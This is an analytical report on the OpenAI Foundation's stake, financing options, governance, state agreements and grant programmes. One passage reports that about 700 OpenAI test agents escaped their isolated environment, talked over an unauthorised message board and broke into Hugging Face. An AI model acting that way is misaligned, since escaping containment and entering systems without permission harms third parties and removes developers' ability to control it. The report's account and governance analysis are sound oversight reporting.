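When a company sells new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller percentage of it. This is dilution, and it doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. Before the $122 billion came in, investors were valuing OpenAI at $730 billion. If the Foundation still held 26%, its stake was worth $190 billion. Afterwards it would have held 22.3% of a company worth $852 billion, which is also $190 billion. (This assumes that the whole $122 billion bought new shares and that the Foundation neither bought nor sold any.)

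Dilution costs existing holders money if the company sells shares for less than they are worth or gives them away. Shares issued to employees also dilute the Foundation's stake, although the company gets their work in return. Fortune reported that the October 2025 restructuring lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft, so more dilution is likely.

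The Foundation's warrant could partly make up for this. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, with the Foundation receiving more equity the further the share price ends above that level. The warrant requires the share price to rise tenfold, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year until late 2040.

Suppose the warrant covers 100 shares, the price started at $1 and the set price is $10. If the shares end at $9, the Foundation gets nothing. At $12.50, the warrant is worth $250, or 20 shares. At $20, it is worth $1,000, or 50 shares. This assumes that the Foundation takes its gain in shares without paying the purchase price in cash, which fits OpenAI's description.

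The test uses the share price, not the value of the whole company. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalization, so a tenfold rise in the share price would take it to $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. If the number of shares grew by a fifth, the company would have to be worth $6 trillion.

Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal depends partly on the size of the warrant, which is undisclosed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over 50% of the company, and Transformer presents the warrant as part of OpenAI's answer to that complaint.

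The tax filing values the rights at $26.8 billion, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the company the warrant covers. Under a standard option-pricing formula, with a 4% interest rate and annual share-price volatility of 40% to 60%, a right to buy one share at ten times today's price in 15 years is worth 20% to 50% of that share. On those assumptions, the warrant would cover between a tenth and a quarter of the company, though the filing may have used a different method. The Foundation would receive only part of that stake, since it has to give up the set price.

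### Selling privately

Shareholders in a private company usually need its consent to sell. In an organised sale, or tender offer, existing shareholders sell to outside investors at an agreed price, and the company raises no money. According to Allocations, OpenAI chooses the institutions that buy in its tender offers and approves other private sales.

OpenAI ran a $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025 for more than 600 current and former employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years and could sell no more than $30 million each. The Foundation would need 34 sales under that cap to raise $1 billion, so it would have to negotiate its own terms. According to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a total of $14 billion.

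Large investors can sell before a public offering too. The venture firm Thrive Capital was selling part of its OpenAI stake in August 2026, according to *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Foundation could arrange a similar sale, or sell some of its shares to investors during a funding round. As a public charity, it would generally owe no tax on the gain. But buyers might want a discount because they couldn't easily resell the shares.

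The Foundation is better placed than Thrive to get permission because it appoints the company's board. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board. If an investor has $1 billion to spend, the same people may have to decide whether the money goes to the company for computing power or to the Foundation for grants.

### Selling on the stock market

An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the general public, would give the Foundation a much larger market for its shares. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reports that OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June 2026 because it expected a leak.

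The likely IPO date then slipped. By the end of June, OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). The finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

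Even a listing in January 2027 would probably come too late to pay for the $1 billion that the Foundation expects to invest by March. Banks that run an IPO usually require existing holders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for about six months, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. The Foundation could avoid the wait by selling some of its shares in the offering, if the banks and the company agreed.

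After the lock-up, US securities rules would still limit how many shares the Foundation could sell, because it controls the company. In any three months, a controlling shareholder can normally sell up to 1% of the company's shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever is larger. At a valuation of $852 billion, the 1% limit would allow sales of $8.5 billion every three months, or $34 billion a year. That is more than three times what the Foundation would need for a 5% payout.

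Inside information is a more awkward constraint on selling shares. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release, so the Foundation may know about a delay before the market does, and it can't legally trade on that knowledge. Corporate insiders usually adopt a written plan in advance that fixes the dates and amounts of their sales. Such a plan would also reduce the effect on the share price, because investors would have less reason to take each sale as a sign of trouble.

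### Dividends, loans and gifts of shares

A dividend would bring in cash without selling shares, but OpenAI is a poor candidate to pay one. Its losses were widening in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Dividends also go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. If the Foundation holds 22.3%, OpenAI would have to pay out about $4.5 billion for the Foundation to receive $1 billion. For the Foundation to receive $10 billion, OpenAI would have to pay out about $45 billion, nearly all of its annualized revenue.

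The Foundation could also borrow against its shares. If it pledged $5 billion of stock for a $1 billion loan at 7% interest, it could start making grants immediately and would owe no tax on the loan, but it would have to find $70 million a year for interest. If the share price then halved, the lender might demand more shares or sell the ones it holds at the low price. Since the Foundation has little income, it would probably have to sell shares to repay the loan anyway. Borrowing therefore makes most sense as a short-term measure, for instance until a lock-up ends.

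The Foundation could instead give shares directly to grantees. OpenAI employees have done something similar. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that many of them moved shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time. They did so partly for tax benefits that the Foundation, which is already tax-exempt, wouldn't get.

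Donated shares are worse than cash for the recipient. A university with a large endowment might be happy to hold them, but a community group can't pay its staff in stock that it needs permission to sell. A $10 million award might also be worth only $5 million by the time the recipient can spend it. If a research group that tests OpenAI's models for safety received OpenAI shares, it would have a financial interest in the company it is supposed to assess.

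### Cash from the company

According to Not For Private Gain, the company already has to provide the Foundation with staff and resources at no cost, under an agreement that neither has published. It could donate cash as well. This would reduce the value of every shareholder's stake, including the Foundation's, which would lose about $220 million for every $1 billion donated. A large gift could also endanger the Foundation's status as a public charity.

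The company could avoid that last problem by buying back some of the Foundation's shares. But a company that is losing money would have to use cash it had raised from investors for other purposes. Regular gifts or buybacks would also give the company's managers influence over the budget of the Foundation, which is meant to supervise them.

### How the Foundation paid for its 2026 grants

The nonprofit's old savings of about $14 million were too small to fund the several hundred million dollars that the Foundation paid out in 2026. Taylor gave no source for the money when he announced the $1 billion plan in March. In December a spokesperson said that the Foundation would use its OpenAI shares to support its mission, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). That statement doesn't establish whether it has sold any.

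The 2025 filing doesn't settle the question either, because the published total is rounded and might not show a few hundred million dollars in cash.

The money seems most likely to have come from a private share sale or from the company. A dividend is improbable because the company is losing money, and the shares don't yet trade on an exchange. If the Foundation raised $500 million by selling shares, that took only about 0.25% of its stake. Its 2026 tax return should show the source, because the form lists donations received, securities sold and dealings with related organisations separately. The 2025 return reached the press only in December 2026, so the 2026 return may not appear until late 2027.

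### Would selling weaken control?

The Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares, a stake of about 22%, and still appoint the whole board, provided it kept its Class N shares. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also makes it hard for new investors to acquire a competing vote. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or any other shares that vote on directors, except some Class B stock.

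The Foundation's power over removing directors is less protected. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but a "non-exclusive right" to remove them. If other stockholders can also vote directors out, and the Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote, selling those shares would make it easier for the other stockholders to remove a director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

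An IPO is a bigger test of the Foundation's control, because new investors may want more say. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's rights will survive an IPO. The Foundation must consent in writing to any change in the company's charter that harms the Class N holder, so it would lose the Class N powers only if its own board gave them up.

### How much would the Foundation have to sell?

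The table starts with a stake of $200 billion, in line with the September 2026 estimate, and compares selling $1 billion of shares a year with selling 5% of the remaining shares a year. In each row, the share price changes once, before the first sale, and then stays the same for ten years.

| Share price | Stake before sales | Share of stake sold in year one to raise $1 billion | Left after ten years at $1 billion a year | Raised in year one by selling 5% | Left after ten years at 5% a year |
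|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $200 billion | 0.5% | $190 billion | $10 billion | $120 billion |
| Doubles | $400 billion | 0.25% | $390 billion | $20 billion | $239 billion |
| Halves | $100 billion | 1% | $90 billion | $5 billion | $60 billion |

Selling $1 billion of shares a year would reduce the Foundation's stake only slightly. Even if the price halved, it would still have 90% of its shares after a decade, and it would have given away $10 billion. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year instead, it would keep about 60% of them after a decade at any price. It would have raised $80 billion at today's price, $161 billion at double the price and $40 billion at half.

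The 5% policy would shrink the value of the foundation's $200 billion stake only if the share price rose by less than about 5.3% a year. But $10 billion a year is a lot of stock to sell while OpenAI is private, about one and a half times the entire employee sale of October 2025. Selling that much would be much easier after an IPO.

### Depending on one company

Few large endowments depend as heavily on one stock as the OpenAI Foundation's does. OpenAI's revenue recently fell short of the company's projections, and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue by August 2026. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman told Vanity Fair that the mission comes before the share price and that if the price drops, "then it falls". The Foundation should want OpenAI's chief executive to put the mission first, but it would bear more than a fifth of the loss if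 the share price fell.

Most US states, including California and Delaware, require charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances make it better not to. The Foundation could argue that it holds the shares as part of its mission. That argument is good for the Class N shares, which give it control, and weaker for ordinary shares that it doesn't need for control.

Diversifying would also make it easier for the Foundation to oversee the company. If halting a release cut the share price by 10%, a Foundation with $200 billion in OpenAI stock would lose $20 billion. If it had moved half of that stock into other investments, it would lose $10 billion.

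The case for keeping the shares is that their value rose from about $130 billion in October 2025 to $190 billion at the price of the $122 billion round. If the Foundation had sold half of them then, it would have missed about $30 billion in gains, less whatever it earned by investing the proceeds elsewhere. But that growth may not continue, and recipients of multi-year grants are relying on fixed amounts. At a minimum, the Foundation should sell enough shares to cover its approved but unpaid grants in cash.

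### The proposed government stake

The Foundation could also lose part of its stake without raising any money for grants. In July 2026, news reports said that OpenAI had proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to the US government. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the shares would seed a "Public Wealth Fund" that passes some of the returns from AI on to citizens, and OpenAI had discussed the idea with White House officials for over a year. Other AI companies would also contribute under the proposal.

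At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether the government would receive new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. The difference is large:

| Source of the 5% | Foundation's cost | Cost to all other holders | Foundation's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | $9.5 billion | $33 billion | 21.2% |
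| The Foundation's own shares | $43 billion | nothing | 17.3% |

Issuing new shares would dilute every holder by the same proportion. Unlike a funding round, the donation would bring in no cash to offset this, so each stake would lose 5% of its value. If the shares came from the Foundation instead, a charity would bear the whole cost of a policy that might win the company political goodwill. The Foundation would lose much more than the $25 billion it has pledged. Not For Private Gain adds that using the Foundation's shares would give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, since its other investors would avoid dilution.

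A charity may give property to a government for public purposes, so the transfer wouldn't necessarily be illegal. But the Foundation's directors would have to show that the transfer served all of humanity better than $43 billion in grants would, and most of them also sit on the board of the company that proposed the idea.

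## Who decides how much is given, and who checks them?

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides how much to give, and nobody outside the board has to approve the amount. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured strong powers for the Foundation over the company, and rights to information for themselves, but they set no rule on spending. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who decide how many OpenAI shares to sell for grants are also responsible for OpenAI's business.

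### From the board to the staff

Taylor chairs both boards. OpenAI describes ten of the Foundation's directors as independent, the exception being Altman.

At most large foundations, an executive director proposes a budget to the board and manages the staff who spend it. The OpenAI Foundation had no executive director for most of 2026. In a March update from OpenAI, Taylor wrote that the board was searching for someone to lead the staff it had just hired. Inside Philanthropy called the executive director "the most important hire OpenAI hasn't made". The job was still vacant in September, according to Not For Private Gain.

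The Foundation has no executive director, so more decisions fall to its part-time directors, and it has been approving about $125 million in grants a month. Each programme has its own head, but only the board can divide the money between programmes. The Foundation has not announced a limit on the grants that staff can approve without a board vote.

In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. One was for a head of grant operations, who would build the systems for making grants on this scale. None of the jobs it named was for overseeing the company.

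### What the attorneys general obtained

States rarely intervene in how a corporation is set up. A spokesperson for Delaware Attorney General Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the few cases usually involve the business activities of nonprofit hospitals. For OpenAI, Jennings hired an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis to support her staff. The talks produced two documents, a Delaware statement of no objection and a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). In each, the state agreed not to oppose the recapitalization as long as OpenAI kept specified commitments.

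The most important commitments protect the Foundation's control. They preserve its power to appoint directors through the Class N shares, and they require the company to get the Foundation's written approval before changing its stated mission, amending its governance guidelines, or selling itself or its material assets.

The Foundation can remove a company director by a vote of its own board, but the company's stockholders can also remove one by a two-thirds majority. Not For Private Gain cites this rule from the company's charter, along with a limit that bars the other stockholders from removing more than a third of the board (three of nine directors) in any 12 months.

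The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote hard to win. If it holds about 22% of the company and opposes a removal, roughly 86% of the other shares would have to vote in favour. If it had sold all its ordinary shares, 67% would be enough. Selling 0.5% of the stake a year to fund grants would barely lower the 86% threshold.

Besides a veto over releases, the memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee oversight of how the company develops and releases models. The committee can demand safety measures even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as the company's directors. The company had to agree to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions, and to send California a copy. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor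 the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so the public can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

The agreement that entitles the Foundation to free staff and resources also covers the company's AI models and research, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's consent.

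The attorneys general also obtained ways to follow what happens next. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of the following:

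- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a significant reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Notice gives the attorney general time to object but no veto, so if OpenAI went ahead anyway, the state would have to go to court. The Foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review one of these transactions, which helps underfunded state regulators but doesn't pay for routine supervision.

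### No rule on spending

The California memorandum sets no minimum payout, no deadline for spending and no requirement to diversify the Foundation's investments. The closest it comes is a promise that the board will have the Foundation carry out its charitable purpose, which the law already required.

The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of what Jennings obtained doesn't list a payout commitment either. None of the 19 numbered paragraphs in the Delaware statement deals with how much the Foundation spends or how it invests. Not For Private Gain matched all 19 to terms in the California memorandum.

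Jennings's office says she focused instead on putting safety ahead of profit, keeping the nonprofit in control, and making sure it was treated fairly in the deal. These were urgent because a mistake in the company's charter would have been hard to correct later, whereas a foundation can increase its grants in any year. But the attorneys general had more leverage before the deal closed than they are likely to have again. They could, for example, have asked the Foundation to publish an annual spending plan, which would have cost OpenAI very little.

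The notice rules don't require the Foundation to warn California before it sells ordinary shares, cuts its grants budget or misses a pledge. Giving some of its ordinary shares to the US government, as OpenAI's proposal for a public stake might involve, probably wouldn't require notice as a change of control either. The twice-yearly meetings are officials' main regular chance to ask about the pace of giving, and the discussions are private.

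### Directors with two sets of duties

People who sit on both boards must put the mission first at the Foundation, but at the company they must also weigh shareholders' interests on most questions. Suppose the Foundation wants to sell $5 billion of stock a few months before an IPO. The sale would pay for grants and make the Foundation less dependent on one company. The company's managers might want it to wait, because investors could take a large sale by the controlling shareholder as a bad sign. The Foundation's board would decide, and its members should consider the company's wishes only as far as they affect the mission. But nine of the 11 members are also responsible for the success of the IPO. The rule that safety decisions must depend only on the mission doesn't apply, because selling shares isn't a safety decision.

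Funding the company's critics creates a similar conflict. If the Foundation gave $20 million to an independent laboratory, which then found that OpenAI's next model made cyberattacks much easier, the grant would have achieved its purpose but might also have delayed a valuable product. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this conflict could bias the Foundation against research that exposes risks in OpenAI's models. The Foundation might also favour job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

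On paper, the mission-only rule removes much of the conflict over safety research, because company directors can't consider profits when responding to a safety finding. It offers less protection to groups that criticise OpenAI's lobbying or its effect on jobs. The test will be whether the Foundation funds organisations that have embarrassed the company, and renews their grants afterwards.

The Foundation could also pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity. The grant fits the Foundation's stated interest in jobs, so it is not clearly improper. But if the company would have joined anyway, the grant saved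 it money.

Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, a startup that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Vélez leads the digital bank Nubank and Vince leads the bank BNY, both OpenAI customers.

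The company has promised that most of its directors will be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. If a business tie to OpenAI or its market ruled a director out, only three of the nine would count as independent. Obsolete made a similar count for October 2025 and found four of eight. Ruling out every such tie is probably too strict, since a large bank that buys software from OpenAI doesn't depend on it the way a startup built on its models might. Taylor's tie is more worrying because he chairs both boards.

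OpenAI says it wants the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who know the business well can supervise it better than outsiders who rely on what managers choose to tell them. But Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a non-voting observer on the company's board and gets the same information as its directors, so the Foundation's directors don't need votes there to stay informed.

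Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, argued to Obsolete that foundation directors have a legal duty to the mission whatever other boards they sit on, and that an attorney general can take them to court for neglecting it. That threat deters flagrant breaches, but it would do much less about a board that keeps finding plausible reasons to put off selling shares for another year.

If the nine overlapping directors stepped aside from a decision about selling shares, only Kolter and Paul Christiano would be left to make it. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and Christiano founded a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Both might have to step aside from some grant decisions too, because the Foundation could consider funding their institutions. Adding a few directors with no role at the company would make both kinds of conflict much easier to handle.

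Not For Private Gain also raises the possibility that the Foundation's powers mainly protect the people already in charge. If most Foundation directors were loyal to the company first, their power to appoint its board would make it harder for big investors such as Microsoft to replace them. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

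### How the Foundation has used its control

When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee's requests for more information before a final review had also led to delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

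This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company submits. But it came from the committee's chair, in a trial where OpenAI was defending its conduct. The models and the reasons for the delays are not public. Neither are the dates, so one or both formal delays may have come before the recapitalization. A delay of a few days to finish some tests would be weak evidence that the committee would stop a major product for months.

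Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" at the same trial, when he was asked whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it didn't, and that the company does that work. That is a fair description of who does the research, but the attorneys general had insisted on keeping the safety committee under the Foundation so that the company wouldn't be the only judge of its own safety. If Taylor, as chair, thinks of the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, he may be slow to give its oversight work the staff it needs.

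A security failure that summer tested the system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. As early as May, some OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating through an unauthorised message board. In late June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

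The committee's power to block a release was of little use here, because the damage happened during testing. Its broader power to review how the company develops models did apply, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. In August, the company also paused some training and testing, and promised new safeguards and an updated safety policy.

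### The September 2026 compliance review

Two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, reviewed OpenAI's record on 20 commitments. They published the results in September 2026 through Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation holds the Class N shares; committee can delay releases |
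| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission first on safety; free staff and resources; independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Second Foundation-only director; first annual report |

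The reviewers could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. "Presumed compliant" mostly means they saw no sign of a breach, since much of the evidence that would prove compliance is private. The training is meant to teach directors on both boards to put the mission ahead of other interests, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps deliver it.

None of the three "potentially noncompliant" ratings proves a breach. The company mishandled the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't show that its directors put profit ahead of safety. The company meets the formal independence requirement because Altman is the only director who works there.

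The complaint about staff is the most useful of the three. The reviewers found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company, and the committee's part-time directors are supposed to supervise thousands of employees. But the company only has to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what that is. If the committee lacks staff because the board never asked for any, the complaint should be directed at the board. The board could also hire its own experts, which would be better than borrowing them from the company they are supposed to check.

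### What has changed since

The OpenAI Foundation dealt with one of the open items on September 9, 2026, when it announced that Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as people intend, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation announced him only as a non-voting observer at the company.

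That makes him the second Foundation-only director, about seven weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum specifies a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware asks only for two Foundation directors who don't serve on the company's board, and the Foundation now has them.

Christiano's background also fits a request that Not For Private Gain made in 2025 for a new director with expertise in the safety decisions that the Foundation can veto. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He strengthens the committee more than he changes the balance of the full board, where directors with seats at the company still outnumber the others nine to two. He kept his government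 position but is to recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models.

By late September, six months after Taylor announced the search for an executive director, the Foundation had not announced a hire. The choice will affect both its grantmaking and its oversight of the company. Not For Private Gain wants someone independent of the company who can help oversee its safety decisions as well as run the grants.

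OpenAI's first annual report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the deal closed, and OpenAI had not published it when the reviewers finished their work in September. They asked OpenAI to include when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee has, and how directors manage their two sets of duties. They also want OpenAI to use the report to argue that the Foundation is spending fast enough. OpenAI does not have to include any of this. The company, not the Foundation, must report, and the memorandum requires it to cover only the company's progress toward the mission.

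## What does the Foundation fund, and how were the priorities chosen?

The Foundation has announced about $805 million for five programmes covering medical research, AI's effects on the economy, protection against AI's risks, community nonprofits, and the use of AI by charities more widely. Its board and staff chose most of these priorities themselves, but outside advice clearly shaped the community fund, which makes up about an eighth of the money.

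### How the list grew

In 2025 OpenAI set up a Nonprofit Commission to advise it on its charitable work. The commission held listening sessions with more than 100 organisations and over 500 people, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI Announces People-First AI Fund* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own post. OpenAI said the participants represented more than 7 million Americans, presumably including the organisations' members and clients. In July OpenAI responded to the commission's recommendations by promising $50 million in grants (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

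The $25 billion pledge, for curing diseases and AI resilience, came three months later. In his March 2026 update for OpenAI, Taylor explained both choices as the Foundation's own judgement. He wrote that AI could speed up medical research, and that more capable models would create problems that society needed to prepare for. He credited the commission with the community fund but not with either of these areas. He added jobs and the economy to the priorities, and said the Foundation had begun talking to unions, small business owners, economists and policymakers about them.

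A civil society programme followed in August. By the autumn, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three "initial priority programs": life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The economic programme was not listed, although it has the largest budget. The Foundation may count it under AI resilience, which it considers the broader subject.

Even *Not For Private Gain* describes the chosen areas as consistent with the Foundation's mission. That standard is easy to meet, because one could argue that almost any good cause involving AI helps AGI benefit humanity. A harder test for each programme is whether it funds work that wouldn't happen otherwise.

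### How the money divides

| Programme | Amount | Share of total | Recipients | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic futures | $250 million | 31% | None named at launch | Pledge |
| Life sciences | over $225 million | 28% | Six research institutions for Alzheimer's; universities and nonprofits for health data | Awards, some not yet final when announced |
| AI resilience | over $130 million | 16% | None named at launch | Awards not yet final when announced |
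| People-First AI Fund | $100 million | 12% | 377 grants to nonprofits | $40.5 million due for payment in 2025, $59.5 million awarded in 2026 |
| Civil society and philanthropy | $100 million | 12% | Common Health Coalition | Award |

The $40.5 million is the only sum here with a clear payment date. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* reported that the Foundation would pay it by the end of 2025, which is consistent with that year's tax filing.

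Life sciences and AI resilience, the two areas covered by the Foundation's $25 billion pledge, account for $355 million, or 1.4% of the pledge.

The 2026 awards in the table total about $515 million, half of the $1 billion that the Foundation had approved by early December. 凤凰网 describes the $1 billion as approved "grant commitments", so it might include the economic futures pledge, which would bring the total to about $765 million. The table also omits a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation because the two foundations share the cost. Even if the OpenAI Foundation paid all of it, roughly $185 million would be unaccounted for. Some of that probably went to the RAISE US workforce partnership and to work on voice technology and farm forecasting that the Foundation announced in September.

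### Life sciences

Jacob Trefethen runs this programme. He came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants.

Trefethen's first project was on Alzheimer's disease. In April 2026, *AI for Alzheimer's* announced that the Foundation was finalising more than $100 million for six research institutions, an average of about $17 million each. Trefethen gave two main reasons for choosing the disease. Medicine has reduced deaths from heart disease, infectious disease and some cancers, but has made little progress against diseases that destroy brain cells. Alzheimer's also seems to have many interacting causes, which makes it a good test of AI's ability to find patterns in different kinds of data.

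The money supports five lines of work:

- **Mapping causes.** The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, will expose brain organoids (small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue) to different combinations of genetic and environmental risks. AI models trained on the results will then help choose the next experiments.
- **Designing drugs.** The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington will use AI to design molecules, working with neurologists at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. More than 100 Alzheimer's drugs have entered clinical trials since 2000, and almost all of them failed or had unwanted side effects.
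- **Opening up data.** Nonprofits such as EvE Bio will create public datasets on how drugs act. The Foundation also wants to expand studies that follow patients over time, and to release data that biotech companies have collected.
- **Finding biomarkers.** The University of California, San Francisco, will look for measurable signs of the disease, such as proteins in the blood, that could improve diagnosis and show sooner whether a drug is working.
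- **Testing old treatments.** Lithium orotate and an off-patent shingles vaccine have both shown some promise, but companies have little reason to pay for trials of products they can't patent.

The last of these has the clearest need for charitable money. The need is less clear for drug design, because a company could patent a successful molecule, although the long record of failure may have put investors off. Trefethen warns that some experiments will give negative results. He also writes that external scientific reviewers helped shape the strategy.

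The second project, Public Data for Health, started in September with more than $125 million for universities and nonprofits. Mahajan and Trefethen point out that AI has begun to produce new knowledge in mathematics, where researchers can check a result without collecting data, but they argue that many of the remaining breakthroughs in biology will require new observations. Some valuable datasets never get made because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

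One recipient, OpenADMET, will build datasets and run competitions to predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers predicted this badly. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, so that later teams can learn from failures that companies usually keep private. A third, the University of North Carolina, will measure the targets on the surface of tumour cells across hundreds of tumours. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines currently have to infer most of these targets from genetic sequences.

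Mahajan and Trefethen also published criteria for future grants. They favour data that are scarce, that measure something directly, or that follow a biological process through several steps, and they want the results to be widely accessible. Open data will help OpenAI train biology models but give it no special advantage, because its competitors can use the same data.

### AI resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, who leads this programme, co-founded OpenAI and worked there for more than a decade before joining the Foundation in March 2026. In early June, he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in grants across four areas.

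In biosecurity, the programme favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, because nobody can predict which one an attacker might design. In cybersecurity, which wasn't on Taylor's March list, it will concentrate on important institutions that, unlike large companies, can't afford AI-based defences. For children and teenagers, it will start with independent research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development. The fourth area is model safety.

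Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safe through building codes, fire departments, circuit breakers and independent testing laboratories. OpenAI's early team thought that AI would benefit society mainly if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making models behave as people intend. Zaremba now considers alignment critical but only one part of the work. He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that "there is no way to align fire" and that even the safest models wouldn't solve the problem of lost jobs.

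The comparison with fire is misleading in one respect. AI models, unlike fire, have designers, and the Foundation appoints the board of one of the leading developers. Electricity is a closer comparison because manufacturers had to make electrical products that passed independent tests. Zaremba's example therefore supports strict outside testing of companies like OpenAI as well as better defences for everyone else.

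### How much goes to model safety?

Model safety is the area closest to the company's own conduct. Zaremba wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that models are safe in actual use, and alignment research. Taylor's March list also included stronger industry standards.

Zaremba's post doesn't name any recipients or divide the $130 million among the four areas. An even split would give model safety $32.5 million, or 4% of the $805 million total. If model safety received the whole $130 million, its share would be 16%. Zaremba promised that the Foundation would share the grants publicly soon, but in the autumn its home page still linked to his June post as the latest news on AI resilience.

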